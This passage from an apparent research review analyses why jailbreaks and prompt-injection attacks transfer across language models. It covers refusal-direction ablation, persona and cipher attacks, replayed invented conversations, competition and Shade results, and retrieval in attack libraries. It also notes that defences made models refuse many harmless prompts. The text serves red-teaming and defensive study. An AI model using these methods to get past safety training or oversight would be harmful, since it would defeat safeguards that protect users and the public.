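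This is good evidence that models with similar behaviour tend to be about equally vulnerable, including across companies. The company was a poor guide, since a defence borrowed from another model by the same provider worked no better than one borrowed at random. However, the map predicts the overall success rate of attacks on a model, not which attacks will succeed.

The defences seem to work partly by making models more cautious about everything. The models that the researchers used to optimise the defences complied with 73% of harmless prompts before the defence was added and only 41% afterwards.

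Helm and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, without changing the weights. Across 100 system prompts for one small Gemma model, the attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. Some of the differences and similarities that testers find between commercial products may therefore come from the system prompts, which testers usually cannot see, rather than from the models' training.

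### How models represent refusal

Jailbreaks have to defeat a model's refusal mechanism. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in several open-weight models depends on a single direction in the space of internal representations. Strengthening that direction made the models refuse even harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. If models from different companies share this mechanism, an attack that suppresses it in one might also suppress it in others.

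*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* studies nonsense strings that a program optimises to defeat refusal, an older type of attack that rarely works on recent models. Three properties related to the refusal direction correlated strongly with whether a string transferred, including how strongly the request activates that direction without the string. The similarity of two requests in meaning correlated only weakly with transfer.

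Whether different models share the same direction is harder to establish, because each model has its own space of representations. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) aligned two models' spaces by rotating one, then transferred the refusal direction from one to the other. They allowed only a rotation because a more flexible mapping could construct a refusal direction for the second model even if the first had nothing like it. They applied the method to architectures that process text very differently from the transformer, the design behind most language models. The table shows how often three of these models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests.

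| Model and part altered | Unaltered | Llama's refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba part | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention part | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction gave 41.5%, about the same as removing the one borrowed from Llama. This is strong evidence that the two models represent refusal in much the same way. The result for RWKV-6 is less clear because removing a random direction did more than half as much damage. The effect on the attention part of Zamba2 was small. In *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, Cristofano (2026) also transferred refusal-weakening changes between eight pairs of models, including GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6V, and takes the results as strong evidence for a universal mechanism.

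Calling the refusal direction "universal" is probably too strong. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that removing it reduced refusals in Command-R and, to a lesser extent, in Mistral and Llama, but increased them in Qwen and Gemma. This is consistent with the results of Bosco and Srinivasan, who took their directions from Llama and Mistral, but it shows the risk of generalising from a few families. Some jailbreaks transfer between Llama, Qwen and Gemma even though these models' refusal mechanisms appear to differ, so a common refusal direction cannot fully explain the transfer.

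Refusal also involves more than one direction within a single model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 categories of refusal and found a different direction for each, although the categories shared a common core. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals of tasks a model cannot do. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), one direction captured 74% to 80% of the variation in refusals of harmful requests in each of three models, which suggests that the models have a similar structure. It captured less of the variation in mistaken refusals of harmless requests. Different models may therefore represent obviously harmful requests in fairly similar ways, with much less similarity for borderline requests.

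In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted the typical change that one class of jailbreak makes to a model's representations and used it to weaken jailbreaks of other classes. This suggests that attacks with very different wording can exploit the same internal mechanism. A library may therefore rely on fewer weaknesses than it has kinds of attack.

Persona attacks don't fit well with the idea that a single shared mechanism explains transfer. According to the later version of Angell and colleagues' study, they transfer far more often than attacks that disguise a request in a cipher. But changing the refusal direction affects them least. When Bosco and Srinivasan strengthened that direction in Falcon-Mamba, the success rate of one common type of attack fell from 98% to 5%, while that of persona attacks fell only from 81.5% to 30%. On Mistral, strengthening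 it did not reduce the success of persona attacks. The attacks that transfer best may therefore work through something other than the direction researchers have studied most. In the talk, Angell similarly suggested that different kinds of jailbreak have different mechanisms.

### Similar gaps in safety training

Safety training can include only a small sample of the ways people might ask for something harmful. If developers choose similar samples, their models may be unprepared for the same requests. Many developers could easily do this because large safety datasets are public. The published data for Tülu 3, a training recipe for open models, includes jailbreaks that people had used in practice. A model trained on such data may resist those jailbreaks but remain vulnerable to whatever the data leaves out.

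AI agents are a plausible example of a gap in training that developers share. Developers have traditionally taught models to refuse in conversation, by writing a sentence, but an agent can also do harm by calling a tool. *Behavior Beyond Text* studies how refusal fails to carry over from text to these calls. In every model tested, weak activation of the refusal direction predicted unsafe calls fairly well, but removing the direction made some models call tools more often and others less. The models share a failure that an attacker could exploit, but its internal cause seems to vary, as we would expect if several developers had independently neglected the same situation.

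Cipher attacks transfer poorly between models, which is evidence against a simple version of this explanation. Most safety training presumably uses ordinary language, so if the simple version were right, encoded requests would probably work on almost every model. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* attributes the poor transfer to quirks of individual models, whereas attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share. The models' inability to decode the requests is at least as likely a reason. In one of Angell's examples, a model misunderstood a request with its vowels removed and gave a harmless answer about remote access to computers. Several models may have the same gap in their safety training, but the attack will work only on those that can decode the request.

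A cleaner test would train two copies of one base model to refuse, using different safety datasets and keeping everything else constant. If both copies failed on the same jailbreaks, omissions unique to either dataset could not explain those failures. If each copy instead failed on jailbreaks that its own dataset barely covered, that would strongly support the safety-training explanation.

### Common data and common ancestors

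Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, so shared data is an obvious possible cause of shared failures. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with three models trained separately on each of 25 pretraining datasets, then made two versions of each model by applying the same safety training and changing only the order of the examples. They collected 20 replies from each version to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared which prompts each version failed to refuse.

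| What two models have in common | Correlation across prompts | Chance that a reliable jailbreak on one is reliable on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Same pretraining data, separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Different pretraining data | 0.779 | 58.7% |

The correlations account for random variation between replies, and a jailbreak counts as reliable if it works at least nine times in ten. Surprisingly, two models trained separately on the same data were only slightly more alike than two trained on different data. Models that came from a single pretraining run were much more alike than either of these pairs.

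Chance differences in training partly determine which jailbreaks work on a model. Chang and colleagues repeated one training run twice with the same data, in the same order, from the same initial weights. Models built on the original and the repeats had an average correlation of only 0.844. Tiny differences in how processors carry out their calculations were apparently enough to change the course of training.

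Data had more influence on how often models failed, accounting for 49% of the variation in overall vulnerability, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety examples. Two companies with similar data might therefore have models that are about equally easy to attack, but with different prompts.

Much of the 0.779 correlation between models with different data probably reflects the general difficulty of the prompts rather than shared weaknesses, since all the models tended to refuse the plainest harmful requests and give in to the strongest jailbreaks. On a subset of 1,212 prompts, the researchers estimated the average effect of each attack template and each request and subtracted both. The correlation between models from the same run then exceeded the correlation between models that shared only their data by 0.525, up from 0.210. This suggests that the specific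 combinations of template and request that break a model are largely specific to its training run. The remaining similarity between separate runs could come from their identical safety training and architecture, or from overlap between the data collections.

Chang and colleagues also replaced the safety data for three of the base models with a mixture from other public datasets. Models from the same run kept almost the same advantage, 0.178 compared with 0.175. The run therefore matters with both safety datasets, although this comparison does not show whether the two datasets leave the same gaps.

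The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs with the same data. In the JailExpert experiments, different sets of entries worked best on Llama-2-7B and GPT-4 Turbo. The two models may well have different flaws, but similar differences can arise between models with identical data and safety training, so they need not reflect any choice the companies made. An entry that works on one company's model may also depend on an accident of that model's training, so library builders should try it on several models before concluding that it exposes a general weakness.

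The largest of these models had only one billion parameters, and larger ones may vary less between runs. The judge also counted too many replies as failures to refuse. Its figure was 53%, which fell to 28% after a check against human labels. However, when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four models, models from the same run still agreed more than models from separate runs.

The pattern of failures is distinctive enough to show whether two models come from the same pretraining run. Using results on 50 randomly chosen prompts, Chang and colleagues could match a model to another from the same run, out of 75 candidates, 98% of the time. A tester could use a similar method to check whether two supposedly independent commercial models share a base model. So far, this method has worked only on models whose safety training was identical except for the order of the examples. Companies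 that build on someone else's base model usually add their own safety training, which might hide the resemblance.

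## Resistant models and one-way transfer

If a shared weakness explains why a library works on many models, it should also help explain why the library fails on others. PIMiner's library, for instance, almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that beat a resistant model usually beat fragile models too, but attacks found on a fragile model seldom beat a resistant one. This one-way transfer would also happen if some models were simply easier to attack, so it doesn't by itself show that all the models share a deep weakness.

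### General fragility and specific flaws

If models differed only in general fragility, an attack that beats one model would usually beat every more fragile model. But an attack that exploits a specific flaw shared by two models can work on both and fail on a third that is more fragile overall.

In the detective-novel test, the success rates of four library entries on three models might look like this.

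| Entry | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Flattery | 70% | 35% | 8% |
| False urgency | 50% | 20% | 3% |
| Asking in Welsh | 5% | 65% | 60% |

The top three rows show general fragility, since each entry does best on A and worst on C, and the entries rank in the same order on every model. The Welsh entry breaks this pattern, which suggests that B and C share a flaw that A lacks, though the tester should first check that A can read Welsh. This exception is not visible in the models' average rates of 54%, 45% and 23%.

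One-way transfer follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a tester sends the same 1,000 attacks to a fragile model and a resistant one, and 400 work on the fragile model, 20 work on the resistant one and 16 work on both. Then 80% of the attacks that work on the resistant model also work on the fragile one (16/20), but only 4% of those that work on the fragile model also work on the resistant one (16/400). The first rate is 20 times the second because 20 times as many attacks work on the fragile model.

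If successes on the two models were independent, we would expect 400 × 20 / 1,000 = 8 attacks to beat both. The transfer rate would then be 40% from the resistant model to the weaker one and 2% in the other direction, which is still a ratio of 20 to 1. The asymmetry is therefore not evidence of a shared flaw. The evidence is that 16 attacks beat both models when we would expect 8, and even that could arise because some attacks are stronger than others against any model.

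### ContextualJailbreak on open-weight models

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer in both directions between four open-weight models. The system invents a conversation that leads up to a harmful request and sends it all to the target as a single query. It tries up to 100 times per request, and the attacker model sees earlier attempts and their scores. The researchers ran it on 50 HarmBench requests, then replayed the successful conversations, unchanged, on the other models.

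A judge scored the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 5. The table gives the share of replayed conversations that scored at least 4, which means nearly complete instructions. It lists the models from most to least vulnerable by their average over five attack methods.

| Found on | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss 20B | gpt-oss 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | – | 64% | 16% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | – | 8% | 6% |
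| gpt-oss 20B | 82% | 70% | – | 24% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 70% | 46% | 72% | – |

Conversations found on the 70-billion-parameter Llama worked on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 92% of the time, compared with 64% in the opposite direction. Between Qwen and the larger gpt-oss model, the rates were 70% and 2%.

Vulnerability explains the table much better than size does. In all six pairs, transfer was higher towards the model with the higher average attack success rate, as we would expect if some models are more fragile in general. Although Llama 70B is more than three times as large as gpt-oss 20B, only 8% of its conversations worked on gpt-oss 20B, while 70% of gpt-oss 20B's conversations worked on Llama 70B.

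In one exception to the ranking, conversations found on gpt-oss 120B worked on gpt-oss 20B more often than on Llama (72% versus 46%), although Llama is more vulnerable overall. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 2%, which fits 50 conversations per source. If so, the gap is about 13 conversations and probably not chance. The two gpt-oss models may share a flaw specific to their family. However, gpt-oss 120B was also the judge, and it may have been more likely to count replies from gpt-oss 20B as successful attacks.

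The search may have exaggerated the asymmetry. The system stops working on a request once a reply scores 5. On Qwen, it reached that score for 62% of requests within ten attempts, compared with 28% on gpt-oss 120B. Many conversations that succeeded on gpt-oss 120B had therefore gone through far more rounds of selection than those that succeeded on Qwen. To check how much this matters, a tester could continue the search on Qwen for as many rounds as gpt-oss 120B needed and then replay the best results.

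### The same conversations on commercial models

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also took 40 conversations that had earned the maximum score on gpt-oss 120B and replayed them on five commercial models. One of them, GPT-4o mini, dates from 2024, so its result is mainly of historical interest.

| Target | Scored at least 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 0 (full refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 (90%) | 11 | 0 |
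| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 (70%) | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 28 (70%) | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 (17.5%) | 3 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 (15%) | 2 | 25 |

The paper concludes that the OpenAI and Google models largely share this vulnerability, and that Anthropic's safety training is substantially more resistant to it. The second conclusion is well supported for this attack. Testing the first requires a count of the conversations that worked on both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5. That count could be anywhere from 16 to 28 of the 40, and it would be about 20 by chance if success on one model were unrelated to success on the other.

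It is also unclear how much the invented conversation contributed to the 70% success rate on GPT-5 and Gemini. On gpt-oss 120B, the original HarmBench requests never succeeded, but the last message of the invented conversation, sent alone, succeeded 48% of the time, presumably because the system had reworded the request into something milder. The full conversation raised the rate to 90%. Milder wording could likewise explain part of the 70% on GPT-5 and Gemini.

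The Claude refusals may not come from the model itself. The researchers reached the commercial models through the companies' public interfaces and noted that a provider might filter messages before or after the model processes them. Such a filter would protect the product without fixing the model's weaknesses.

### A public prompt-injection competition

Human attackers produced a similar asymmetry in a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants attacked 13 models and succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts. An attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and show no sign of it in its final reply. Programs checked most of the actions, and a language model judged the replies. The platform hid the models' names, and the organisers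 asked companies to turn off any external filters.

Attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3% and Kimi K2 at 4.8%. These rates are low partly because the attempts include drafts that participants never submitted for judging. Participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 main scenarios and against Opus in 13. On every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

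The organisers then selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran each one once on the 13 models and two others, leaving out the computer-use attacks for models that can't read images. Attacks that had succeeded against a resistant model transferred much more widely than the others.

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 44% to 81% |
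| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often use simpler strategies. They also released 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but failed on every closed model.

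Unequal success rates alone do not explain why the Opus attacks transfer so widely. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, was vulnerable to 16% of all the selected attacks but to at least 44% of those that had beaten Opus. The Opus attacks were also clearly more successful than average against other models.

The attacks on Opus may have transferred better for reasons that have little to do with a fundamental weakness. Only 44 of them entered the test, and they came from a minority of the scenarios, probably the easier ones. Comparing them with attacks on other models in the same scenarios would remove this advantage. A small number of skilled participants also disproportionately affected the results, and they could develop an attack on one model before trying it on another. An attack recorded as beating Opus may therefore have begun as an attack on Gemini. The estimates are also imprecise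 because there were so few attacks. A transfer rate of 44%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 59%.

Some attacks may also have failed to transfer by chance. At least half of the attacks that first worked on a Claude or GPT model worked again on that same model, but many did not.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the most vulnerable model during the competition, but the reused attacks succeeded more often against Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) than against Gemini (45%). Part of the reason may be that Gemini had a specific weakness that most of the other models apparently lacked. Attacks on it succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through its screen, compared with 8.9% when it used ordinary tools, whereas computer use was the safer of the two settings across all the models.

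The competition also produced one good candidate for a specific weakness that models share. A group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Because the wording hardly changed, tailoring to each model cannot explain these successes. Dziemian and colleagues attribute them to something the models have in common, such as how developers train them to follow instructions. But a single participant wrote all 63 attacks, and the count of nine models covers only successes. Distinguishing a specific flaw from general fragility would require knowing how often the same text failed on each model, and whether it failed on any of the more fragile ones.

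### Optimised strings that did not transfer

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) popularised the idea that one attack might break many language models. Its program optimises nonsense strings to make a model begin its reply by agreeing. This requires access to the model's internal calculations, so an attacker would typically develop a string on an open-weight model and then try it on closed ones. The paper compares these strings with attacks on image-recognition systems, which remained a problem despite years of research on defences.

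Later experiments found that transfer is uneven. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* tested models that are now well out of date. It found that strings optimised on Llama 3.2 transferred better to a Qwen model with less thorough safety training than strings from Qwen did to Llama. Some strings also worked on many requests besides the one they were optimised for, while others worked on few. If strings differ this much in general strength, the strongest may work against several models without exploiting any flaw specific to those models.

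Transfer failed most completely between two versions of the same model. *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defence against optimised strings, reports that strings with high success rates on a base model never succeeded on versions adapted with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This happened even though the base and adapted versions share their architecture, pretraining and nearly all their weights.

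The strings must have depended on details that a little extra training can change. Jailbreaks in ordinary language seem more robust, since most of the reliable ones in the experiments by Chang and colleagues worked across models from the same pretraining run. Those models differed only in the order of their safety examples, but the contrast suggests that a library of general strategies may still work on a model where stored strings no longer work. A new model's resistance to stored strings is therefore weak evidence that it lacks other weaknesses.

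*Snare* attributes the failure to LoRA changing which strings work, so the optimiser could perhaps find new ones for the adapted model. Rerunning it on that model would show whether the model had become more resistant in general or had only stopped responding to the old strings.

### Reused and fresh attacks on current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a September report on the model's capabilities and safety, allows this kind of comparison for prompt injection. The figures describe very recent models but not the latest one, since Anthropic announced an upgrade in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

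Gray Swan reused 1,804 attacks from its competitions that had transferred well between models. It generated new attacks with Shade, an attacker it trains partly by reinforcement learning. Shade had practised on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, and then made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. Gray Swan has also built a stronger version of Shade for coding, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. In all the tests below, the target models used extended thinking and did not have Anthropic's additional defences against prompt injection.

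| Model | Reused attacks, within 15 tries | Shade, coding | Stronger Shade, coding | Shade, computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 56.9% | 0.07% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.7% | 86.9% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 90.9% | 0.18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 0.3% | 19.5% | 2.25% |

The first column gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 tries, and the others give the share of all attempts that succeeded. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant to the reused attacks, with an attack success rate of 9.2%. Most had rates between 24% and 53%. Because Gray Swan selected attacks that transfer well, this test is better for measuring general fragility than for finding a flaw specific to one model.

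Anthropic left out models that participants had attacked in the recent competitions. It explains that competition attacks are often tailored to their target models, which makes those models look worse than other models. If so, even attacks that transfer well are partly specific to the models they were developed on.

Fresh attacks were far more successful in coding. The stronger Shade succeeded against Opus 5 on 91% of attempts and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. The test was severe because Shade had trained on the same scenarios, which a real attacker normally could not do. The scenarios also differ from those in the test of reused attacks, so the gap between 4.8% and 91% does not isolate the effect of using fresh attacks.

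Fable 5.1's 57% is also misleading because it describes the whole product and shows little about the model's own weaknesses. When a classifier judges a request too risky, the product passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every success of the stronger Shade against Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Those requests may have been less dangerous, however, since the classifier had diverted the ones it judged too risky.

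Sonnet 5 gives a clearer comparison, because the original Shade's coding test passed none of its requests to another model. The original Shade succeeded in 7 of the 40 scenarios, while the stronger attacker succeeded in 36 of them with the same number of tries. Someone who saw only the earlier result might have concluded that Sonnet 5 lacked the weaknesses of the older models Shade had trained on.

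These models also do not have a consistent ranking. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the four in coding, but Opus 5 did better in computer use, which was tested on only 14 scenarios. Thinking cut the stronger Shade's success rate on Sonnet 5 from 40% to 19%, but on Opus 5 the rate was slightly higher with thinking (91%) than without it (85%). General fragility is a useful first approximation, but a single number cannot show how a model's resistance varies with the setting and with thinking.

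Adaptive attacks also have an advantage in jailbreaking. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judges agreed. The models resisted most attacks. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that revised themselves after each attempt.

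### Why a model resists a library

A model may be resistant because its training removed the weakness. The difference between Google's models supports this. Of the competition's reused attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. Greater general ability does not seem to be enough to make a model resistant. Across the competition's 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.31, which could easily be chance) between scores on a difficult science exam and attack success rates.

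If training can remove a weakness, that weakness is not inevitable in language models, even if most current models have it. This would weaken the claim that a library whose attacks work on many models has found a fundamental flaw.

The other explanation is that the library contained no entry suited to the resistant model. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues developed all 40 of their replayed conversations on gpt-oss 120B, so the search didn't select for conversations that would work on a Claude model. Seven still worked on Claude Opus 4.7, and a search that used that model's replies as feedback would probably have found more. The jump from 7 to 36 scenarios on Sonnet 5 shows how much more a better attacker can find on a model that had looked resistant.

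Both explanations are probably partly right, and which is more likely in a given case depends partly on how the attacker worked. The failure of replayed conversations on Claude is weaker evidence that a weakness is absent than the failure of PIMiner's adaptive attacker on Claude Opus 4.5. But participants in the competition did find attacks that beat Opus 4.5, and those attacks worked on many other models. Opus 4.5 therefore seems to share some weaknesses with those models, though exploiting these weaknesses in Opus 4.5 takes a rarer attack.

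A better test would be to build a library on the resistant model, with as many tries as the builders allowed on the fragile ones. If a capable attacker still found almost nothing, training would be the more likely explanation. If the attacker found entries that worked on the resistant model but failed on the fragile ones, the resistant model would have flaws of its own. Entries that worked on all the models, at similar rates on the same requests, would suggest a shared weakness that the original library had missed.

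Developers could also test a model before and after safety training, running both the old library and a fresh search on each version. If the old library's success rate fell from 40% to 5% and the fresh search's fell from 60% to 10%, the training would have removed most of the weakness. If the fresh search's rate fell only to 55%, the model would mainly have learned to resist the old entries.

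## Retrieval, library growth and the utility problem

An old library can fail on a new model even if it contains an entry that would work, because an attack system tries only a few entries on each request. The retrieval key determines which ones, so it affects which weaknesses a test can find and which models seem to share them. It matters more as the library grows, since there are more entries to choose from but usually no more tries.

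### Four ways to index an attack

AutoDAN-Turbo, JailExpert and PIMiner all use different retrieval keys. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a fourth system, which attacks AI agents that write and run code.

| System | Retrieval key | The system picks an entry when |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | The target's last reply | The target refuses much as an earlier target did |
| JailExpert | The change of meaning between request and attack | The entry's type of rewriting has its usual effect on the new request |
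| PIMiner | The documented scope of a strategy | The strategy's record covers similar tasks and models |
| RedCodeAgent | The risk scenario | The new request describes a similar risk |

AutoDAN-Turbo's key is the only one of the four taken directly from the target's behaviour during the attack. A reply often contains clues about why an attempt failed, but many refusals are formulaic. If a model refuses every request in the same words, the system will keep retrieving the same entries. Two models that phrase their refusals alike will face similar attacks and may seem to have similar weaknesses. A model that refuses in an unusual style will get poorly matched entries and may look more resistant than it is.

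Wang and colleagues index JailExpert's entries by what the attack did to the request. An embedding program turns the original request I and the finished prompt J into vectors, Φ(I) and Φ(J), and the key is the difference between them:

Δ = Φ(J) − Φ(I)

Entries with similar differences form a group. JailExpert applies a typical pattern from each group to a new request, then starts with the group whose result best matches its average difference. This ranking does not use the target's replies, but success and failure counts from earlier attacks influence later choices. Different models therefore face the groups in roughly the same order, which makes their results easier to compare. However, the groups reflect changes in the text rather than the weaknesses the attacks exploit.

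Each of PIMiner's strategies has a file that records which models and tasks it suits. According to *Agent Against Agent*, a separate router model reads a summary of each file and chooses up to three strategies for a task. If none seems suitable, it can choose a blank template, and the attacker starts from scratch. Because the router takes the target model into account, existing records can limit which models a strategy is tested on. If a file recommends a strategy only for Claude models, the router may never choose it for Gemini, and nobody will find out whether Gemini has the same weakness.

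When a strategy succeeds on a new kind of task or model, PIMiner widens its documented scope. A wider scope gives the strategy more chances to succeed and collect examples. This feedback may help explain why two strategies account for about 80% of PIMiner's examples. That figure alone doesn't show that most of the models' failures come from two weaknesses.

RedCodeAgent compares both the general risk scenario and the specific description of the risk with those of past successes. It also penalises long attacks:

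score = scenario similarity + description similarity − ρ × length of the past attack

Suppose one entry has similarities of 0.90 and 0.80 and took 12 steps, while another has similarities of 0.80 and 0.75 and took three. With a penalty ρ of 0.02 per step, the scores are 1.46 and 1.49, so the less similar entry ranks higher. The penalty makes the system faster, but it may hinder the study of transfer. In the Gray Swan competition, the attacks that beat the most resistant models transferred best. Such attacks probably take longer to develop, so the penalty could lower their ranking.

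### What a failed search shows

A failed search shows that a model resisted the entries the system tried. How much we can infer from this about the rest of the library depends on the retrieval key.

Suppose a library has 100 entries, and only one exploits a weakness in model B. That entry succeeds 60% of the time when used. The system retrieves three entries per request, but the retrieval key is unrelated to this weakness, so the right entry has a 3% chance of being among them. The chance of success is then 1.8% per request, and the chance of missing the weakness over 20 requests is 0.982^20, or about 70%. A tester who initially saw a 50% chance that the weakness existed should lower that only to 41% after the search fails.

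The calculation assumes a fresh selection for each request. If the key returns the same three entries every time, perhaps because B always refuses in the same words, the chance of missing the weakness rises to 97%. If the attacker used the right entry on all 20 requests, it would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Testers can avoid much of this problem by trying every entry on every target for a sample of requests. With 50 entries, 20 requests and one try per combination, this takes 1,000 attempts per model. Recording which entries the system retrieved takes less work and lets readers distinguish the entries that failed from those it never tried. Testers can also have the system retrieve the same number of entries at random for comparison. If random retrieval does just as well, the key adds nothing, and any library lift comes from the entries in general.

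### Minton's measure of utility

Adding entries makes it more likely that a library contains something useful for a new model, but every entry also has a cost. Steven Minton studied this trade-off in the 1980s with PRODIGY, a planning program that learned control rules. A control rule tells the program which options to pursue or ignore at a given point in its search. The program must check whether each rule applies, and Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, made it a condition of effective control knowledge that its cumulative benefits outweigh the cumulative cost of these checks. Minton's measure of a rule's value expresses the same condition:

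utility = (application frequency × average saving) − match cost

The application frequency is how often the rule applies, the average saving is how much work it avoids when it does, and the match cost is the average work needed to check whether it applies. If the utility is negative, the program would do less work without the rule, even if the rule is correct.

An unchanged entry can go from useful to harmful. In the detective-novel test, suppose the attacker model reads a 50-token description of each strategy before each request. (A token is a short piece of text, typically a word or part of one.) One strategy is flattery, and its saving is the number of tokens the attacker would otherwise have used on further tries. The figures below are invented.

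| Entries in the library | Requests on which flattery is used | Average saving when used | Match cost | Utility per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 1,000 tokens | 50 tokens | +150 tokens |
| 50 | 8% | 800 tokens | 50 tokens | +14 tokens |
| 200 | 4% | 500 tokens | 50 tokens | −30 tokens |

As the library grows, the attacker chooses newer strategies for some of the requests where it used to choose flattery. The saving also falls, because without flattery the attacker would now find another good strategy sooner. The match cost stays the same and eventually exceeds the benefit.

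A designer who wants efficient attacks should then delete the entry, but a researcher looking for weaknesses might want to keep it, because an entry that is useful on only 1% of requests could be the only one that exposes a particular flaw. Minton's measure is based on the work an entry saves, and it would need another term for what the entry reveals about a model.

### Swamping in rule systems and case libraries

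Anthony Francis and Ashwin Ram extended the analysis to case-based reasoning in *The Utility Problem in Case-Based Reasoning*, a one-page paper from 1993. They distinguish two classes of utility problem. In search-space problems, what the system has learned makes the search worse. For example, some planners store a sequence of moves as a single new move, which gives them more options to consider at every step. Francis and Ram blame these problems on badly designed learning algorithms. Performance problems, which they later renamed architectural problems, arise because a growing memory takes more work to access and match.

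Swamping, the most common utility problem, belongs to the performance class. It occurs when searching the whole memory takes more time than its contents save, as happened in PRODIGY. A related problem occurs when individual items are so complicated that each takes too long to match.

Francis and Ram, in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, then worked out when swamping should begin. Suppose a problem takes C steps to solve without any learned knowledge and C′ steps with it, and each step costs R. The saving is (C − C′) × R. A control-rule system checks its rules at every one of the C′ remaining steps, while a case-based system retrieves a case once and then adapts it. If M is the added cost of one retrieval, swamping begins when

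- M > (C − C′) × R / C′ for control rules
- M > (C − C′) × R for cases

For instance, if learning reduces 1,000 steps to 50 and each step takes one unit of computation, learning saves 950 units. The control-rule system retrieves 50 times, so each retrieval can use at most 19 units before the saving is gone. The case-based system retrieves only once, so it can use all 950. If a retrieval takes 0.1 units for every stored item, swamping begins at 190 rules or 9,500 cases.

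Francis and Ram conclude that case-based systems are more resistant to swamping, though not immune. If retrieval time keeps rising with the size of the library, it eventually exceeds any time the library could save. Parallel hardware would slow the rise without stopping it. Their conclusion rests on a mathematical model that assumes a step of adaptation takes about as long as a step of ordinary search. They noted in 1993 that researchers had made few systematic attempts to measure the trade-off in very large case libraries.

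Attack libraries can have both classes of problem. A long list of strategies takes longer to read, which is a performance problem. It may also lead the attacker to use three of its five tries on unsuitable ideas. This is closer to a search-space problem, and it can lower the success rate even if reading the list takes no time.

### When context is the scarce resource

Modern agents store procedures much as attack systems store strategies. Each procedure is saved as a skill, which is a file of instructions for a type of task, such as filling in a spreadsheet. The agent usually sees only the names and short descriptions of its skills, and opens a full file when it judges the skill relevant. Research on skill libraries is useful here because it varies library size directly.

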